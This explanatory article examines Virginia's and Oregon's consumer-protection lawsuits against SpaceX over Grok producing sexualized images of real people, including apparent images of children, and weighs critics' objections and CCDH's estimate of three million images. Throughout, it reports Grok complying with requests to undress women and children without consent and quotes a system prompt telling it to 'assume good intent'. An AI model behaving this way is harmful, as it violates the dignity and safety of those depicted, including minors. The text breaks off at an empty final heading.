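# Criticism of Virginia's and Oregon's lawsuits over Grok's sexualized images, and SpaceX's response

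## The two lawsuits and the objection that they were coordinated

On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon each sued SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, over sexualized images of real people that users had made with Grok. Grok is an AI chatbot that SpaceX has built into X, its social network. The two states accuse SpaceX, X and SpaceX's AI subsidiary of leaving out safeguards that would have stopped such images, while assuring the public that the safeguards were in place. The company denies neglecting its users' safety and blames the people who misused the tool. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Four days after the filings, the campaign site Reclaim the Net attacked the suits.

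### Grok and the images of December 2025 and January 2026

Musk launched Grok in 2023, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2026). SpaceX has since absorbed X and Grok's original developer, xAI, which is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. People can use Grok inside X or through a separate app and website. Its tool for making and editing pictures and video, Grok Imagine, came with a "Spicy" mode for sexualized output. In *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, Silverman (*Newsweek*, 2026) says Spicy mode turned AI-generated images into sexualized video clips.

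Most of the trouble came from Grok's image editing. According to Virginia, its image generation and editing features reached all users in December 2025 (Rankin, Associated Press, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, 2026). On X, a user could reply to a photograph someone else had posted, tag @grok and ask for an altered version, without the consent or knowledge of the person pictured. Users soon asked Grok to "undress" women and children. The Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL DEMANDS ACTION FROM XAI* (2026) cites an analysis that counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over a 24-hour period. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group whose study both states cite, later estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days.

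The lawsuits sort these images into three categories. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual images of minors, whether real or AI-generated. Non-consensual intimate images (NCII) are nude or sexually explicit images of a person made or shared without that person's consent. *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, from the Attorney General of Virginia, adds "other non-consensual sexualized images", a wider category that includes images of people in bikinis or underwear.

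By January 2026 the backlash was international. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok, and other countries opened or widened investigations. xAI responded by limiting image generation and editing to paying users. On 14 January X's Safety account announced technical measures to stop the @grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. California opened an investigation that week, and on 16 January its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease and desist letter (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, began a separate investigation, according to State AG Report's *AGs Step Up AI Accountability*. In a class action, private plaintiffs accuse the company of supplying the tools that turned their childhood photographs into abuse material.

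### What Virginia and Oregon filed

Both states sued under consumer-protection statutes, which forbid businesses to deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. The particulars differ somewhat.

| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Jay Jones (Democrat) | Dan Rayfield (Democrat) |
| Court | A state court in Richmond | Multnomah County Circuit Court |
| Defendants | Several Musk companies, including SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI | Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SpaceX), X Corp., SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC |
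| Statute | Virginia Consumer Protection Act | Unlawful Trade Practices Act |
| Civil penalties | Up to $2,500 for each willful violation; Virginia is to prove the number at trial | A penalty for each violation, in an amount Oregon will request at trial; the whole claim exceeds $1 million |
| Other relief | An order against further violations, surrender of profits from the alleged violations, legal costs | A permanent injunction, surrender of profits, attorney's fees; Oregon also demands a jury |

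Under consumer protection law, an attorney general has to show that the company misled consumers or treated them unfairly, but does not have to prove that it committed a crime with any particular image. The evidence therefore concerns what the company promised and how it designed and sold its product. Jones presents the case as one for the "millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X" and who, he says, were misled about their data and images. But the images most directly hurt the people shown in them, some of whom may never have used X.

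The deception claim rests on the companies' public assurances. X claimed "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, and xAI's policies prohibited it. Virginia argues that the companies violated the statute by claiming to have put safeguards in place and enforced them when they had not. It singles out X's January statements about revealing clothing as false or misleading, because users could still make such images through the standalone app and website. According to Silverman, the 14 January announcement concerned the @grok account on X, so a defendant could answer that it was accurate about that account. The states would then have to persuade a court that ordinary readers took it as a promise about Grok in general, or that it was untrue even of X.

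Oregon also alleges that the companies knew people could exploit image generators to make CSAM and NCII and failed to disclose the risk. Its evidence that they knew includes the companies' own reports to the CyberTipline, the US reporting system for suspected child exploitation. Oregon also calls some of the practices "unconscionable", a legal term that roughly means so unfair that the law forbids them even if nobody lied. This claim gives Oregon a way to win that does not depend entirely on what consumers believed.

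Both states also criticize Grok's design. According to Oregon, Grok lacked industry-standard protections: adequate red-teaming before release (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave so that its developers can fix the faults), filters on both requests and finished images, independent evaluation, and effective monitoring of the ways users got around restrictions. Virginia says that most other major developers, by contrast, designed their products so that users could not produce sexualized images. It also quotes Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that steer its behavior, which included a direction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that a person is underage.

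Both attorneys general attribute the missing safeguards to a commercial motive. Virginia alleges that Grok was lagging behind its rivals and that Musk and colleagues saw sexual content as a way to set it apart. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) gives the core of this argument, including the line that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". Virginia also argues that the January restriction to paying customers did not end the making of such images and only made it profitable. This commercial motive is the most serious allegation in the two cases and probably the hardest to prove. Marketing slogans and a permissive system prompt are public, but the states will presumably need internal documents or testimony to show what executives intended by them.

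How much money is at stake depends on what a court counts as a violation. Blair and Lewis (2026), in *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*, give Virginia's figure as "up to $2,500 per violation". If a judge counted a dozen misleading statements, Virginia could collect at most $30,000 in penalties. If the judge counted one violation for each of a million Virginians with an account, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. An injunction could matter more to the company than either sum, since it might determine how Grok works.

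### Reclaim the Net's objections

Reclaim the Net is a website that campaigns for online free speech and privacy. In an article of 27 November 2026, its writer Cindy Harper objected that the two Democratic attorneys general had worked from the same plan, that their complaints define harm very broadly, and that the suits would make a platform liable for images its users create.

Apart from SpaceXSI, which has an obvious interest in the matter, Reclaim the Net is nearly the only public critic of these suits. It is an advocacy outlet with a settled position on government regulation of online speech, which is a reason to check its claims but not to dismiss them.

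### What the two states coordinated

Harper is right on the facts that the states coordinated, and neither state hid it. Jones's office announced that it had filed "in collaboration with" Rayfield, who had brought a "separate but similar action". Oregon's announcement, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026), used the same words about Jones and included a statement from him. The two states also criticized Grok's safeguards in similar language. Virginia's complaint describes weak safeguards as "not a failure but a feature", and Rayfield told the press that the company considered their absence "a feature, not a bug".

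Both states also hired the law firm of Matthew Platkin, a Democrat and former attorney general of New Jersey, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc also found that the suits cannot have surprised SpaceX, which had told investors in an October securities filing that Virginia was weighing legal action.

Coordination between the states would not determine whether the allegations are true. A judge in Richmond will apply Virginia's statute and a judge in Portland will apply Oregon's, and neither has to follow the other's reading of the law. A central claim in both suits depends on whether X's assurances were false, regardless of who drafted the complaints. States often pool their work against a large company, partly because few of them could match its legal budget alone.

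Coordination could matter legally if it were evidence of an improper motive. A company may argue that a state has singled it out in retaliation for protected speech or for its owner's politics, and Musk's prominence in Republican politics would make that an obvious argument to try. But the company would need to prove retaliation, and two officials of the same party filing on the same day is weak evidence, particularly when both could point to a public controversy that was already ten months old. SpaceXSI did not make the argument in its statement on the suits.

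The partisan reading also has to account for what happened in January. On 23 January 2026 a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI, with Oregon and New Mexico among the signatories. They warned that Grok's outputs might violate state and federal law, both civil and criminal. The DC Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* lists what they wanted from xAI, namely a plan to:

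- make Grok incapable of producing NCII or CSAM;
- eliminate the images it had already produced;
- act against users who had generated illegal content;
- let every X user decide whether Grok may edit their content.

Republicans and Democrats thus agreed, ten months before the lawsuits, that punishing users was not enough and that xAI should change the product. The letter was also coordinated, and several of the offices that signed it published the same demands in nearly the same words. This suggests that shared language is weak evidence of partisanship.

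Still, the letter supports the two suits only in part. Its signatories asked xAI to explain its plans, which commits an attorney general to much less than a lawsuit does. They also acknowledged some progress. The North Carolina Department of Justice wrote that xAI's recent measures "appear to have reduced" the number of sexualized images, while urging the company to make sure that they worked. The letter's first demand, as the DC office phrased it, covered nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, but the two suits also include pictures of people in revealing clothing. Bipartisan agreement on the gravest images may not extend to that wider category, or to the theory that the company defrauded consumers.

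That theory is something like a playbook, but Baltimore used it eight months before Jones and Rayfield did. The city sued xAI in March 2026 under its own consumer-protection law, arguing that the company had promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant while it generated sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Insurance Journal, citing the city's lawyers, called Baltimore the largest city to have sued over such images.

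New Mexico followed on 1 December. Willis (2026) reported in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* that Attorney General Raúl Torrez filed an 83-page complaint that names Musk personally, which Virginia and Oregon did not do. Torrez had already joined a state representative in January to announce a proposed Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026), a summary of the state's announcement on a small website, places the case in a state court in Santa Fe County and gives the penalty sought as $5,000 for each willful violation of New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act.

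Much of Torrez's case resembles the earlier two, including the complaint about "spicy" marketing and missing safeguards, but some allegations are new. New Mexico alleges that Grok produced dozens of pornographic and sexualized images of New Mexicans, adults and minors, without their knowledge or consent, and that xAI trained Grok on photographs from X without notice or consent. It also alleges that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the defendants. If Torrez can produce those warnings, they would bear directly on what the companies knew, which Virginia and Oregon must also establish. The New Mexico suit does little to answer the charge of partisanship, however, because Torrez is a Democrat too. Bonta and Mayes, who opened the investigations in California and Arizona, are also Democrats, so the bipartisan effort of January has not carried over into these cases.

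Coordinated lawsuits burden the defendant whether or not they have merit. A company facing similar suits in several states has to answer each one, hand over documents in each, and face penalties that add up, so it may settle before any judge decides whether the legal theory is sound. The use of a private firm raises a related concern, since a firm whose fee depended on the penalties would have its own reasons to seek large ones. These are fair questions about how states litigate, and a settlement would leave them unresolved.

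The objection is strongest on the evidence, because the two complaints do not rest on independent investigations. Both draw heavily on the same investigative journalism, as Rankin observed, and both rely on the CCDH study for the scale of the problem. An error in that study would therefore weaken both cases, and Oregon's repetition of a figure adds no support to Virginia's use of it.

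## What the complaints count as a sexualized image, and how consent would be checked

Harper's second objection is that the complaints define harm so broadly that jokes and mild edits fall into the same case as the sexual abuse of children. The range is wide, but these are consumer-protection suits, in which even a lawful picture can help show that a company broke its promises.

### Where a bikini picture falls

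The objection applies mainly to the states' widest category, "other non-consensual sexualized images", which covers bikini and underwear pictures of adults that are neither CSAM nor NCII. This category is not always clearly distinct from NCII. Virginia's Attorney General alleges that Grok could turn a single photograph into a realistic picture of someone "partially nude", which might mean with bare breasts, which would be NCII, or in underwear, which would not.

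The line is even harder to draw with children. Federal law on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) covers sexual conduct and also the "lascivious exhibition" of a child's genitals or pubic area, which some courts have found even in pictures of clothed children. An ordinary photograph of a child at the beach is lawful, but altering it to show the child in a sexual pose and very little clothing may well make it CSAM. The 35 attorneys general who wrote to xAI in January were worried about such cases, and the DC Attorney General quotes their complaint that Grok had shown children "in minimal clothing and sexual situations".

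For adults, the laws on intimate images cover much less than the states' widest category of sexualized images. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Virginia and Oregon have their own criminal laws, and all three laws now cover realistic fakes as well as real photographs.

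| Law | What the picture must show | What the law forbids | Does it cover an adult in an ordinary bikini? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | "Uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus, or post-pubescent female nipple", sexual fluids, or sexually explicit conduct | Publishing it without consent; with a fake of an adult, the publisher must also intend harm or cause it | No |
| Virginia's intimate-image law | A person nude, or undressed "so as to expose the genitals, pubic area, buttocks, or female breast" | Maliciously sharing or selling it in order to "coerce, harass, or intimidate" | Usually not |
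| Oregon's intimate-image law | "Uncovered human genitals, pubic areas or female nipples", or sexual conduct | Disclosing it in order to harass, humiliate or injure the person | No |

These laws apply only when somebody shares a picture. A man who uses Grok to make a picture of a colleague in a bikini breaks none of them if he keeps it to himself, and usually none if he posts it. Other laws, such as those on harassment, might apply to what he does next. But the colleague could not use the federal removal process, because the picture is not "intimate" as the Act defines it.

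Some pictures of clothed people fall under the intimate-image laws. A skimpy enough bikini exposes the buttocks, which, of the three laws, only Virginia's mentions. The Sizzle, an Australian technology newsletter, reported that Grok had put people in see-through clothing and added simulated semen to their pictures. The federal definition covers sexual fluids on any part of a person's body, clothed or not. So a court would have to look at what each kind of picture shows and could not treat everything short of nudity as lawful.

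A large part of the scandal probably falls outside these laws. AI Forensics, a research group, examined 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. More than half showed people in underwear or bikinis, and 2%, or about 400, depicted children, according to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions*. Some of the adults may have asked for the pictures themselves, so not everyone shown in underwear or bikinis was necessarily a victim.

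Reports differ on whether Grok's early edits included full nudity. The Sizzle said Grok did not create fully naked images of people. PhillyVoice described users asking for anything from bikinis to complete nudity, though Grok did not necessarily produce what they requested. Virginia alleges that Grok did produce nudes. If The Sizzle was right about those first weeks, most of the pictures of adults from that period belong to the states' widest category, and the two suits depend on that category more than their talk of child abuse would suggest.

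Eight US senators treated such pictures as a separate problem before Virginia and Oregon did. Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026) noted that on 13 January they wrote to X and other AI companies asking for information about non-consensual "bikini" and "non-nude" images. The two states are instead seeking penalties.

### The bikini, the toaster and the muscles

Harper illustrates the objection with three pictures from the litigation: Musk in a bikini, a toaster in a bikini, and a test image in which Grok gave a person larger muscles and tighter clothing. The objection works only against pictures cited as examples of harm. These three sound absurd in a case about sexual abuse, but a complaint can also cite a picture as evidence of something else.

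Musk posted the Grok-made picture of himself on 31 December 2025, according to PhillyVoice, and also shared one of a SpaceX rocket decorated with a woman's naked body. Musk consented to his own picture, so it cannot be a non-consensual image. It makes sense only as evidence of what he knew and how he promoted the product. Gizmodo, reporting on a separate suit by teenagers, took Musk's posts as a sign that he was aware of the trend at the time.

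That inference is reasonable but limited. The post shows that Musk knew Grok could put a real person in a bikini and was happy to advertise it. It does not show he knew that users were doing this to strangers or to children. Musk said at the time that he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok. To prove that he knew, the states would need more evidence, such as the staff warnings that New Mexico alleges.

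The picture of the toaster, which Musk also shared, is weaker evidence of the same sort and adds almost nothing to the picture of Musk himself. Since a toaster is not a person, the states can only be using the picture to show his attitude. A jury might conclude that he was laughing at a trend that was humiliating people, or equally that he thought the feature was harmless fun. The second conclusion would weaken the claim that the company knowingly sold something dangerous.

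Such posts do fit a broader argument about responsibility. Winters (2026), director of AI and privacy at the Consumer Federation of America, told regulators in January that the images resulted from "foreseeable and purposeful choices by individuals at the company". An executive who jokes publicly about a feature at least knows it exists and has chosen to leave it on.

Harper has a better point about the muscles. That picture altered somebody's body, and Virginia appears to use it to show that Grok's moderation was still weak and that Grok did not ask about consent. The Record reported that both states allege Grok can still make NCII and other non-consensual sexualized images. But many people would want bigger muscles and a tighter shirt from an ordinary photo editor. If Virginia counts the result as a sexualized image, the category has no clear limit. If Virginia means only that Grok never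 asked about consent, the test is relevant, but it shows only that Grok didn't ask about an edit few people would mind.

Virginia could have relied on more serious examples. *Grok Nonconsensual Sexual Images Lawsuit*, a page on a website for prospective plaintiffs, reports that *The Guardian* found people could still use the Grok Imagine app to turn photographs of clothed women into "provocative" videos after X had announced its restrictions. Such a video is evidence of both weak moderation and a plausible harm, and would give Harper less to mock.

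### What X itself promised

X's January promise about the @grok account is a good answer to the charge that Virginia and Oregon made up a category, because it also covered "revealing clothing such as bikinis". The states therefore have to show only that X broke that promise, not that a bikini picture is unlawful.

X's promise was broader than the states' own category in one respect, because it made no exception for people who had agreed to the edit. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article in an AI newsletter, reports that the restriction on the @grok account applied to paying and non-paying users in every jurisdiction. If the account kept making such pictures, X's statement was false whether or not anyone in them objected.

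In October 2025, a Richmond judge rejected TikTok's early challenge to a Virginia lawsuit, ruling that the state's claims were legally sufficient under the Virginia Consumer Protection Act, according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia's Lawsuit Against TikTok Gets Green Light to Proceed in State Court* (2025). Jones's Republican predecessor, Jason Miyares, had filed that case. The ruling is only mildly encouraging for Virginia's Grok lawsuit, because it concerned different statements by a different company and decided only that the TikTok case could continue.

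However, the promise supports less of the definition than it may seem to, mainly because X made it on 14 January. The images CCDH measured dated from 29 December to 8 January, so none of them could have broken it. For that period the states need older assurances. The "zero tolerance" policy is one, but it covered the sexual exploitation of children, not adults in bikinis. Jones also accuses the company of "false reassurances" that users' data and images would be safe on X. Those reassurances are broad enough to cover a bikini edit, but courts often dismiss vague boasts about safety as sales talk, and they would be much harder to prove false than a specific statement about clothing.

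The promise was also limited outside the @grok account, where Grok was to refuse pictures of real people in bikinis only in places where such pictures were illegal. The intimate-image laws of Virginia and Oregon do not usually cover bikinis, so this gave people in those states very little. Musk had similarly said that Grok would refuse to produce "anything illegal". Promises like these let a company point to how narrow the law is. Silverman quotes SpaceXSI's November statement as condemning "explicit images of real people made without their consent", which would also leave out most bikini pictures.

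Oregon's claims about undisclosed risks and unconscionable practices do not depend on a promise, so to cover bikini pictures, Oregon has to argue that making them is itself a serious wrong. That argument is respectable, because a woman who posts a photograph of herself at work has not agreed to appear half-dressed in front of strangers, and the January letter from the attorneys general described people using Grok's images to harass women and girls. The argument would be much harder to make about an edit that only tightens a man's shirt.

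Harper is right that the states mix grave harms with minor ones, but they have a sensible reason. If Grok had no adequate filter on its finished images, the same omission allowed the CSAM, the nude fakes and the bikini edits, and it would be odd to sue over each separately. A judge can also separate them later. The states could win on CSAM and NCII and lose on everything milder, so the breadth of the category does not by itself defeat either suit.

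The mixing could still be unfair to the company in two ways. First, Virginia's maximum penalty is the same for every violation, however grave. If a court counted each image as a violation, only the judge's discretion over the amount would distinguish a bikini edit from a picture of an abused child. Second, Virginia's announcement has "Child Exploitation" in its headline, which could give readers a mistaken idea of what most of the pictures showed. Of the three million sexualized images that both states cite, an estimated 23,000 appeared to depict children. That is a terrible number, but it is less than 1% of the total.

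A court order would have to specify which requests Grok must refuse, and "sexualized" is hard to turn into a filter. "Revealing clothing such as bikinis" is easier, and SpaceX could hardly claim not to understand the phrase, since the company chose those words itself. An order in those terms would cover most of the pictures people complained about without restricting pictures of muscles.

### Whether asking for consent means checking identity

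Virginia says that Grok should have asked whether the user had the consent of the person in the picture. Harper infers that a chatbot can check consent only by checking identity, and that everyone who uses Grok would therefore have to prove who they are. Harper overlooks several simpler measures, but the worry is a serious one for a site that campaigns for privacy, because anonymous accounts protect dissidents and whistleblowers as well as harassers.

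The simplest check would be for Grok to ask, before it edits a photograph of a real person, whether that person has agreed. This would require no documents and no new data except the answer. Users could lie, and those who set out to humiliate someone probably would, so the question would not protect many victims. It might stop a few people who had not thought about consent, and a false answer would make it difficult for a user to claim later that the edit was an innocent mistake.

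The "assume good intent" line in Grok's system prompt helps explain Virginia's complaint, since it is close to the opposite of asking about consent. British MP Jess Asato makes the same point in a claim against xAI. Her lawyers allege that the prompt imposed "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and that Grok therefore carried out requests other chatbots would refuse, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026).

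Asato's case also shows why asking users beforehand whether they have consent would not be enough. JURIST describes one video, made from a television interview she gave, in which a group of men assault her. It included details that no user had requested, such as her clothing being pulled up. If that is right, even an honest user with permission for one edit might receive another that the person in the picture had never agreed to. A filter on the finished video might catch this.

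A second possibility is that Grok could refuse to put any real person into revealing clothing, whoever asks. It would sometimes misjudge whether a photograph showed a real person or whether the result was too revealing. It would also refuse people editing pictures of themselves, and couples who had both agreed. But it would not need to know anyone's name. X promised this kind of block for the @grok account in January, without announcing identity checks for everyone, and Virginia says that most other major developers already prevent users from making sexualized images. This largely answers the claim that protecting people from such edits requires everyone to identify themselves.

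Harper's worry is better founded if the company wants to keep the feature but limit it to people who have permission, because it would then have to verify consent. It might compare a user's face with the face in the photograph, or ask the person pictured for approval. Both methods involve collecting sensitive information, and the second could involve people who have never used Grok. Even so, the checks would apply only to users who wanted revealing edits of real people and to the people pictured.

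The January letter to xAI, which both Virginia and Oregon signed, made a more modest request. It asked for a way for X users to decide whether Grok may edit their content. An account setting would not require users to show a passport, since X already knows which account posted a photograph. But the person who posts a picture is often not the person in it. A former boyfriend could leave editing switched on for every photograph he posted of a woman. The setting also would not affect pictures that people uploaded to the separate Grok app.

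The Take It Down Act offers another model, in which only the person pictured has to identify themselves. To have a platform remove an intimate image, that person sends a signed request with its location, their contact details and a good-faith statement that the image is not consensual. But the process begins only after the picture is online, and people may have copied it many times by then.

Virginia's account of what Grok should have done does not require identity checks on every user, but the litigation could still lead to them. If SpaceX added a question about consent and users lied, a state might argue that the question was a sham, and the company might agree to stricter checks in a settlement rather than give up the feature. The City of Baltimore (2026), in its own suit against xAI, already complains that the company sold Grok without "meaningful guardrails, age verification, or disclosures".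 Age verification can require an identity document or a face scan, and a broad version could apply to every user. It would keep some children away from sexual content, but it would not show whether the person in a photograph had agreed to the edit.

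## The estimate of three million sexualized images

CCDH's estimate of three million sexualized images is probably sound as a rough count of the images that meet its definition. CCDH did not count non-consensual images or victims, although people often quote the estimate as a count of one or the other.

### How CCDH reached the total

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published the figures on 22 January in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). Grok had posted about 4.6 million images on X between 29 December and 8 January. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 of them and worked out what share was sexualized. According to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* article also published on 22 January, an image counted as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position,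 in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

CCDH then scaled up its results from the 20,000 images in the sample to 4.6 million images on X, so each sampled image represents about 231. The first three columns of figures below come from CCDH's results, as reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

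| | Images in the sample | Share of the sample | Estimated total on X | Sampling error (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sexualized images | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 | about ±31,000 |
| Those that appeared to show children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 | about ±4,500 |

The last column uses the standard margin of error for a random sample, 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share and *n* is the number of images sampled. For the main total, the margin is about 0.7 percentage points, or 1% of the estimate. The figure for children is much less precise because it rests on only 101 pictures. Another random sample might easily have contained 85 or 115 , so the total could plausibly be between 19,000 and 28,000.

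Oregon also quotes the same totals as rates. Three million images over eleven days come to 190 a minute, and the 23,338 images of children come to one every 41 seconds. Some press reports get the period wrong. The Record gives it as eight days, which would make the first rate about 260 a minute.

Both rates are averages over a period when Grok's output was very uneven. Using data from the analytics company Tweet Binder, Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk shared the picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting that day. CCDH's total of 4.6 million also covers 29 and 30 December, leaving about 200,000 images for those two days, so the two totals are consistent.

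CCDH has a stake in the dispute. Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending when the Grok study came out. The group now calls itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm, and it publicizes the two states' use of its research as a step toward "legal accountability", according to Newsroom America's *Kerry Washington-Produced Documentary Tells Story Behind CCDH's Fight for Digital Accountability* (2026). CCDH's stake is a reason to look closely at how it classified the images, because the classification depends more on judgment than the arithmetic does.

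### Errors in sorting the images

Sampling error accounts only for chance in selecting the 20,000 images, not for images that CCDH put in the wrong category. If an AI tool regularly misclassified sportswear as underwear, a sample of two million images would contain the same mistake.

CCDH's results table describes the counts as "based on AI-assisted analysis", but a spokesperson called the sample "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Both descriptions would be accurate if an AI tool sorted the images first and people then checked its work. "Manually reviewed" could mean that people looked at all 20,000 images or only at the ones the tool flagged. In the second case, they would have caught its false alarms but not the images it missed.

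Small mistakes in classifying images can add more error than sampling does. If CCDH wrongly counted 200 more images than it wrongly left out (1% of the sample), its estimate would be about 46,000 too high. That is more than the sampling margin of 31,000, but it would barely change a figure of three million.

A later study of Grok gives good reason not to trust an unchecked AI count. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) used an AI model to examine 50,041 public conversations in which Grok had produced an image. The model flagged 2,643 as cases where a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. One of the researchers reviewed all of these and rejected 1,117, or 42%. CCDH's error rate was probably lower, because the study's model had to judge what the user wanted as well as what the picture showed, which CCDH's did not.

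Errors matter more in the count of sexualized images of children because that count is so small. If CCDH had mistaken one in 400 of the other images for a sexualized picture of a child, about half of the 101 would be wrong. People can check 101 pictures by hand fairly quickly, but they cannot always tell a 17-year-old from a 20-year-old, especially in a picture that AI has altered. CCDH could also have mistaken some children for adults, which would make the estimate too low.

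### Swimwear and consent

One criticism of the estimate is that CCDH counted swimwear and underwear as sexualized, so a picture of an adult in a bikini, in an ordinary pose, would qualify. This raises the count considerably and means that the three million images are not all nudes.

AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of images showed people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis. If the same was true of CCDH's sample, removing every such image would cut the sexualized share from 65% to about 12%, or roughly 550,000 images. This calculation is crude because the two groups covered different days. It also removes too much, since many people in minimal attire were probably also in sexual poses. A stricter definition would therefore give a total between half a million and three million.

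The criticism is weaker against the estimate for children. Some of the 101 images may have shown children in ordinary swimwear, and some may not legally be CSAM, so the states should not treat 23,000 as a count of CSAM. But Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH's examples include a child's "before-school selfie" that someone used Grok to change into a picture of the child in a bikini. Even if half of the 101 images were innocuous, the estimate would still be more than 11,000.

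The other criticism, that CCDH did not measure consent, more seriously undermines how people use the main total. Engadget noted that CCDH did not take users' requests into account. CCDH therefore could not tell an edited photograph of a real woman from a picture of an invented one, or a malicious edit from one that people requested of themselves. The Independent described the images as photorealistic, but a photorealistic picture can show someone who does not exist. The definition would also cover Musk's picture of himself in a bikini.

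OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, adds "non-consensual" to CCDH's estimate, making it "around 3 million non-consensual sexualized images". Nobody knows how many of the images were non-consensual. It could be most of them, given how many women complained and how the trend began, but CCDH's sample can't establish that.

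Fontana and colleagues came closer to measuring consent by checking whether users wrote as if they were the person in the picture. Of the 1,526 requests that remained after the human check, 57 were worded that way and 1,469, or 96%, referred to the person as someone else. Wording is imperfect evidence of consent, because a user can have a friend's permission or pretend to be the person pictured. The 96% also does not apply to CCDH's three million, because the researchers had already discarded pictures of invented people. It does suggest that users who asked Grok to sexualize a real person very rarely meant themselves.

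Consent does not affect the estimate for children, who cannot validly agree to a sexualized picture of themselves. CCDH did not look at the requests, so it is unclear how many of the 101 images showed real children rather than invented ones. The answer affects the number of identifiable victims, but the states' category of CSAM includes AI-generated images of both real and invented children.

### The images that stayed online

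According to Oregon, nearly 30% of the sexualized images of children that CCDH found were still publicly accessible in posts on X a week or more later. CCDH checked on 15 January and put the share at 29%, or about 29 of the 101 such images it had found. Because the sample is so small, the share among all such images on X could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 38%. Scaled up in the same way as the other totals, 29 images would correspond to about 6,700.

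The period of "a week or more" runs to 15 January, a week after the last day of CCDH's sample. The finding shows that X had not found and removed these pictures by then, but not that X ignored reports about them. The Record's wording is easy to misread because it says the images were still available a week or more after they "were flagged", which suggests that somebody had reported them to X.

X or the users had removed about 70% of the images of children from public view by 15 January. X deserves only partial credit for this, because CCDH found that anyone with an image's direct web address could still open it after the post had disappeared.

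### Other counts of Grok's images

CCDH was not alone in counting. The table compares its result with three others.

| Source | Period | Amount examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | Sexualized images of anyone, including swimwear and underwear | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
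| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | More than 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations with images | Intimate images of real people that users explicitly requested | About 3% |

The *Times* count is the best check on CCDH's estimate. The reporters used one AI model to find images containing women and another to identify which of those were sexual, then reviewed a selection by hand. They applied the result to the 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexual images of women, a figure they called conservative.

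The 41% figure leaves out men and children, which explains part of the gap between it and CCDH's 65%. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal attire presented as women. If that also held for CCDH's images, counting only women would lower its figure to about 53%. The rest of the gap probably reflects a stricter standard for what counts as sexual, differences in the days covered, and mistakes by the AI models.

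AI Forensics also checked its work by hand, but on only 100 images, which is enough to confirm a share of about half to within ten percentage points. Its finding that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger can't be compared directly with CCDH's 0.5%, because it includes images that were not sexualized and people who looked 18. AI Forensics also used an AI model to judge the ages.

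Some estimates were higher and others lower. The researcher Genevieve Oh calculated in early January that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized, according to TechSpot. The analysis that the Illinois Attorney General cited found 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour, or about 112 a minute, compared with CCDH's 190. But it covered a single day, while CCDH's figure is an average over eleven days.

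The 3% found by Fontana and colleagues does not prove that CCDH exaggerated, because their sample begins more than a month after X limited image generation to paying users and announced its block on revealing edits. They also required an explicit request, which CCDH did not. The treatment of swimwear explains little of the difference, because Fontana and colleagues also counted requests to put a real person in a bikini. They had no comparable data from before the restrictions, so they drew no conclusion about whether the problem had grown or shrunk.

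### What the states need the figure for

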